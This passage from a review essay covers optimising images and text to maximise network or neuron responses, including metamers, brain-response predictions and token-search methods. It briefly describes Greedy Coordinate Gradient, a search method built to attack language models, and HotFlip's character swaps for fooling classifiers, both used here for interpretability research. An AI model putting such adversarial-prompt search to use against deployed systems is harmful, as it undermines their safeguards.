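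Other work finds weaker agreement on typicality. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, describe the correlations in earlier studies as modest. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used an existing experiment in which 30 to 33 people looked at five images from a category and picked the most and least typical. They tried to predict both choices for 785 categories, using features from five networks and three theories of how categories work:

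- Prototype: an image is typical if its features are close to the average of the category.
- Exemplar: an image is typical if many known members have similar features.
- Decision bound: an image is typical if it scores highly on a weighted sum of features, as in the last layer of a classifier.

A strong stimulus maximises the third kind of score. The decision-bound models were clearly the best at classifying images, but a prototype model predicted typicality best. The prototype model got both choices right 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and about 33% for predictions from other people's answers. Its lead over some of the alternatives was not significant. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the highest-scoring image is the one people would call most typical.

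Even perfect agreement about photographs would not guarantee agreement about other images. Two people could rank photographs of a thousand dogs in the same order and still disagree completely about an image that scores higher than all of them. Similarly, Golan and colleagues' networks agreed on ordinary digits but disagreed on optimised ones.

### Recording from neurons

Researchers have optimised images for living neurons in two ways. Ponce and colleagues (2019) searched without a gradient, as Xiao and Kreiman did for networks. They showed monkeys images from a trained generator, recorded how strongly a visual neuron fired and used the best images to breed the next batch. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) instead fitted a network to predict neurons' responses, ran gradient ascent on the network and tested the resulting images on the monkeys' neurons.

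Bladon and Bent cite Bashivan and colleagues' study as an example of ascent finding patterns more effective than any natural image. They also warn that some features may come from the generator, as with classifiers. It is harder to establish that an image is a strong stimulus for a neuron than for a network, because a neuroscientist can show a monkey far fewer photographs in a recording session than the million anyone can test on a network.

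The images that neurons prefer seem to be simpler than those that network units prefer. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* reports on images evolved for neurons in the ventral stream of two monkeys, the chain of brain areas that handles object recognition. By one measure, the typical image evolved for these neurons was less complex than about 94% of ImageNet photographs. Images evolved for AlexNet units were also simpler than photographs, but more complex than those for neurons. The paper concludes that AlexNet probably responds to features that the neurons only partly prefer. Some of the difference could come from the search, because a neuron's response to the same image varies, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

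Neurons may be more sensitive to small, well-chosen changes to an image than people's behaviour suggests. According to Gaziv and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that individual neural sites in monkeys were about as sensitive to such changes as units in the corresponding layers of adversarially trained networks. The networks also reliably identified directions of change to which the sites were unexpectedly sensitive. Yet it took about twice as large a change to alter people's answers as to alter a robust network's, possibly because the brain combines signals from many neurons, so an image that disrupts one neuron's response need not alter the person's answer.

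The results for TRIBE v2, including the fourfold response of the face area, are predictions, not recordings.

Bladon and Bent also optimised images for six other brain areas. They maximised the target area's average predicted response minus the average for the rest of the cortex, so that the ascent wouldn't raise predictions everywhere. The images for the early visual areas had small edges and curves, which grew larger from the first area to the fourth. The images for an area that responds to motion had streaks like those in a photograph of something moving fast, although the ascent produced only still images. The images for an area that responds to scenes and buildings showed parallel lines but no recognisable place.

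These images broadly agree with what neuroscientists already knew about most of the areas, which is evidence that TRIBE v2 has learned more than a few accidental associations. The size of a predicted response is less reliable. The colour face image reached 0.343 and the grey one 0.339, but the colour image contained fine texture that Bladon and Bent consider adversarial. The ascent can raise the predicted response by exploiting errors in the model as easily as by finding what the brain area prefers.

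### Images that match inside the network

Even if people recognise a network's strong stimulus, they may not recognise many other images to which the network responds in the same way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers, which are images that cause nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network. The term comes from human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green.

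Feather and colleagues started from noise and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the activity caused by the photograph and A′ is the activity caused by the new image. Because each stage of these networks depends only on earlier ones, a match at one stage carries over to all later stages, including the class scores. They kept only metamers that matched far better than random pairs of photographs did and that the network put in the same class as the original.

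A metamer produces about the same logits as an ordinary photograph, so it isn't a strong stimulus. But if the network ignored only the differences that people ignore when naming an object, people would recognise every metamer as the same kind of object as the one in its matching photograph.

In each experiment, about 20 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, and these images resembled the original photographs. People's accuracy was close to chance for metamers from the last stages of ten vision networks, and many of these images looked like noise. The result was the same for two networks that recognise spoken words, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

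Metamers were still hard for people to recognise when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. A smoothness prior also helped with an ordinary AlexNet, but less. So part of the improvement in recognisability seen in robust networks' strong stimuli also appears in images with ordinary scores.

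Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers even easier for people to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the link between robustness and recognition was weak and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well. One had extra smoothing before it reduced the image's resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual area. People recognised the metamers of the version with extra smoothing far more often.

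Networks that predicted brain activity well did not always produce recognisable metamers either. The first five vision networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a standard test of how well networks predict neurons' responses. Across a larger set of networks, scores for four visual areas did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers. This is a reason to measure the brain's response to an optimised image, as Bashivan and colleagues did, even when a model predicts responses to photographs well.

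If people see a dog in an image optimised for "dog", and the features they recognise did not come from an image prior or the starting image, then the network's dog score must depend partly on features that people associate with dogs. Given these results, though, one recognisable image can't rule out that an image that looks like static would produce the same dog score, and nearly the same internal activity, as a picture of a dog.

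People's disagreement with a network seems to come largely from that network's peculiarities. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet50, but recognised those from adversarially trained versions more often. How well other networks recognised a network's metamers was also a good predictor of how well people recognised them. Someone who makes a strong stimulus could therefore test it on several separately trained networks before recruiting participants. If only the original network assigns it to the class, people probably won't recognise it. If the other networks agree, the stimulus still needs to be tested on people, because networks can share patterns that people can't see.

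## Can strong stimuli be made in text?

Text can't be changed in small steps the way an image can. If a pixel value rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the result is still a valid image. A language model, however, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a logit for every possible next token. The vocabulary has no token 1% of the way from "dog" to "wolf", so a small gradient step doesn't lead to another valid input. Trying every string isn't feasible either, because the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary shared by GPT-2 and GPT-3 can form about 10^47 strings of ten tokens.

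Inside the model, though, each token becomes a list of numbers, called its embedding, that can change gradually. The main methods differ in how they get from the gradient of an embedding back to a real token.

### Rounding to the nearest token

One approach treats the embeddings like pixels:

1. Start with a few arbitrary vectors in place of tokens.
2. Follow the gradient of the score with respect to the vectors.
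3. Replace each finished vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The last step, rounding to the nearest token, can ruin the result. Suppose each embedding were a single number, and the only tokens were at 1, which scores 0, and at 3, which scores 4. Ascent could reach 1.4, which scores 10 but rounds to the token at 1, even though the token at 3 scores higher. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, give low scores after rounding as a reason to avoid this approach.

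Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reduced the problem by keeping the vectors close to real tokens throughout the ascent. Inspired by class images such as the optimised goldfish, they looked for strings that maximise the probability of a chosen next word. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, say the resulting strings were not very sensible and seem closer to adversarial examples than to feature visualisation.

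The best-known finding came from a side investigation in which Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. The same strange tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute", and a version of GPT-3 responded to other such tokens with evasions or insults. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), the open model GPT-J correctly copied only 17 of 85 strange tokens, but all of 100 English words and all of 100 nonsense strings. The likely cause is that the models had hardly ever seen these tokens, because the vocabulary came from web text that included shop software and game logs, while the training text left much of this out.

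The strange tokens aren't strong stimuli, because nobody optimised them for a score, but they can cause problems for any method that rounds vectors to the nearest token. In GPT-J, many of them lie about 0.06 from the average of all embeddings, while the mean distance for all tokens is 1.00. A blend of many ordinary tokens could therefore round to a token that the model never learned to use. The risk depends on the model, since the strange tokens in the largest GPT-2 model tend to lie unusually far from the average.

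### Swapping one token at a time

The other main approach uses the gradient only to suggest replacements, so the input always consists of real tokens. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The gradient with respect to the list therefore has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including the absent ones. The estimated effect on a score S of replacing token v with token w at position t is

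ΔS ≈ ∂S/∂x_{t,w} − ∂S/∂x_{t,v}

where x_{t,w} is the entry for token w in the list at position t. This equals the gradient with respect to the embedding, multiplied by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings. If that gradient is (3, −1), replacing a token at (1, 1) with one at (2, 1) should raise the score by about 3, and replacing it with one at (1, 3) should lower it by about 2.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. The estimate is fast because one backward pass replaces a separate forward pass for every possible swap, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains. Testing every swap in a ten-token input with GPT-2's vocabulary would take about 500,000 forward passes.

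Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers developed in 2023 to attack language models, turns the estimate into a search:

1. Start with a string of tokens, for example random ones.
2. Estimate the effect of every swap with one backward pass.
3. Make a few dozen copies of the string, each with one token replaced by a randomly chosen token from those with the best estimates.
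4. Run the model on each copy and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 is essential because the estimates are poor. They rely on a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, but swapping a token is a large change. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) checked the estimates on 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, those near the top of the ranking improved the score hardly more often than those near the bottom, although the top ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimates were also too low for many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

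The search also often gets stuck. Repeated runs from the same starting string typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest activation in a collection of ordinary text. Cardoso and colleagues' own method therefore starts without gradients. It builds many strings by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeps the highest-scoring strings, and then improves them with swaps. It beat GCG on 70% of 486 features.

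*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) uses another method for models of proteins, whose tokens are amino acids. The method hides some of the amino acids in a sequence, directly raises the target neuron's activity and samples replacements from the model's altered output. After many rounds, it keeps the sequence that activated the neuron most.

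### Fluent dreaming

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues added a term that rewards fluent text, much as an image prior rewards natural-looking pictures. For a string t of n tokens they maximise

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ_i log p(t_{i+1} | t_1, …, t_i)

where f is the score, such as a neuron's activation, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. The sum is the log probability of the string. Most image priors only stand in for the probability of an image, but a language model can calculate the probability of a text directly.

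The best λ varies between features, so the search uses eight values from 0.1 to 10 at once. It starts with random strings of 12 tokens. In each round it makes 32 variants of every string by replacing one token, pools them, and keeps the best string for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one string and continues from that one, which helps it escape local maxima. A run of 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds.

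The table shows some of the results for the next token "dog" in Pythia-12B. The score is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. Perplexity measures how unlikely the string is. A perplexity of 72 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 72 equally likely tokens. A typical perplexity for 12-token passages of Pythia's training text is about 40.

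| String | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 1.13 | 94 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 6,718 |

The higher the score, the less the string reads like English.

Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on one neuron. Almost all the strings that activated it above 5 were phrases that introduce an example, including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" also activated it strongly, much as a gull responds strongly to an egg that exaggerates several properties at once. Many unrelated strings activated the neuron below 5, so the strongest strings showed only part of what it responds to. The highest activation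 in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run is unreliable.

### Comparison with ordinary text

For this neuron, the optimised strings reached higher activations than the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of training text. Their activations were 1 to 1.5 units higher even at the same level of fluency. Optimised strings also activated random directions in the model's internal activity more than the best passages from 100 million tokens did, when there was no limit on fluency. But when Thompson and colleagues counted only optimised strings with a perplexity below about 400, the ordinary passages activated these directions slightly more.

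*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison for 205 features from two language models. The features came from sparse autoencoders, like those Gorton and Lewis trained on ResNet18. Thompson and colleagues' method beat the strongest dataset example on 95% of the features. GPT-4o, which had seen the dataset examples and a written description of each feature, beat it on only 17%.

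The 95% looks better than the result for random directions partly because Graham and colleagues accepted strings with perplexities up to about 8,100 as fluent. The last string in the table would fall within that limit if perplexities are roughly comparable between models. People's fluency ratings closely followed perplexity in their study, which supports using it to rank strings but doesn't justify the limit they chose.

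Optimised strings also corrected some interpretations of features. The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature's written description was misleading, since the feature mostly responded to the number "1". Shabalin and colleagues thought that one feature represented prohibited things, until the optimised strings turned out to be mainly about meetings.

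### How much fluency is needed?

A fluency term can add features of its own to the optimised text, as an image prior can to an image. Shabalin and colleagues found that Gemma assigned high probabilities to fragments such as " increa" and " secon" at the very start of a text, so optimised strings tended to begin with them. They solved this by putting the usual opening of a chat message before the string.

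Fluency may also matter less for text than a prior does for images. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate strings for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency term to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, and stronger fluency terms lowered the activations. Even without the term, strings with higher activations were easier to interpret (correlation 0.65), and most strings with higher activations than the strongest dataset example showed a clear pattern. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found no connection between an image's score and how recognisable it was.

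The raters had an advantage, because they saw an explanation of each feature and its strongest dataset examples first. Recognising a known pattern in a string is easier than working it out from the string alone.

The result is plausible anyway, because real tokens already act as a kind of prior. An optimiser can spread faint evidence over an image's 150,528 pixel values, but in text it has to use at least one whole token to add any evidence. Twelve tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 hold at most about 190 bits, while an uncompressed image of the usual size holds about 1.2 million. The word "canine" in the table is readable even though the string around it is not.

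*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mixture in unintelligible prompts for six models. The last token was often understandable and strongly affected what came next. Some of the other tokens were keywords loosely related to the output, and the rest were filler that unrelated tokens could replace.

Many different strings can also produce nearly the same output. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) replaced readable prompts with gibberish that had similar effects, even on other models. These twins resemble model metamers more than strong stimuli, because the search matches the effect of an ordinary prompt instead of maximising a score. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on children's stories. The twin of a sentence about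 Bob showing a picture he had printed includes "display colours page wipes Pete", and the most influential token in the twin is its final exclamation mark.

In the same analysis, such prompts contained many tokens that are rare in the training text. A simple classifier could distinguish them from natural prompts using the model's internal activity, as Geirhos and colleagues' classifier could distinguish optimised images from photographs. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions read out from each layer for a prompt and its twin diverged in the middle layers and converged again only in the last few.

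### Optimising a label instead

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, use gradients to find a word that describes a feature, not a text that activates it. They ask a language model whether each word in a text is an example of a certain concept, and compare the answers with the feature's activity. The concept starts as a blend of tokens with probabilities p, and its embedding is the average of the tokens' embeddings weighted by p. Gradient descent changes p to reduce

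L = L_acc + λ_ent H(p) + λ_kl KL(p‖q)

L_acc is high when the model's answers don't match the feature. H(p) is the entropy of the blend, which is 0 for a single token and 0.69 for an equal mixture of "animal" and "rabbit", so this term pushes the blend towards one real token. The last term penalises tokens that have a low probability under q, the model's own prediction for that place in the question.

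The method found "animal" for a feature active on animals, "number" for digits and number words, and the Chinese word for "Chinese" for Chinese text. For mammals it found "mamm", although the vocabulary contains "mammals". The features were artificial and either on or off, and Schulz and Fallows adjusted the method's settings for each one.

Unlike a search for a strong stimulus, this procedure tests a label on many ordinary words, so the result depends on which words are chosen. When the texts contained few animals other than mammals, the method returned "animal" for the mammal feature, because the broader label caused few errors. For palindromes it returned "a", since the language model couldn't recognise palindromes even when given the right label. The method can only find one-token labels, and each label needs a separate optimisation.

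### No fixed list of classes

The comparison with image classifiers is weakest for next-word prediction. An optimised goldfish image should look like a goldfish, but a string that makes "dog" likely only has to lead up to the word. Thompson and colleagues had to ban "dog" from the string because the search often repeated it otherwise. A token can also have several meanings. Graham and colleagues tried to rewrite a sentence in a story so that the next word, describing a healthcare plan, would be "rash". The search produced a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made the word likely in its medical sense.

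It is also unclear whether the strings for "dog" are strong stimuli. Thompson and colleagues do not report scores for natural examples, which would be passages where "dog" comes next. A familiar sentence such as "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" might well give "dog" a larger lead than 4.57. For internal features, this comparison has been made, and optimised strings often score higher than natural examples, but a feature has no name to specify what its examples should have in common.

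A text classifier with a fixed list of topics would be a closer match for an image classifier. The swaps in *HotFlip* were designed for such classifiers, and choosing swaps that raise the logit for "sport" could produce a text that scores higher than any real sports report. The classifier does not give the probability of a text, so the fluency term would have to come from a separate language model.
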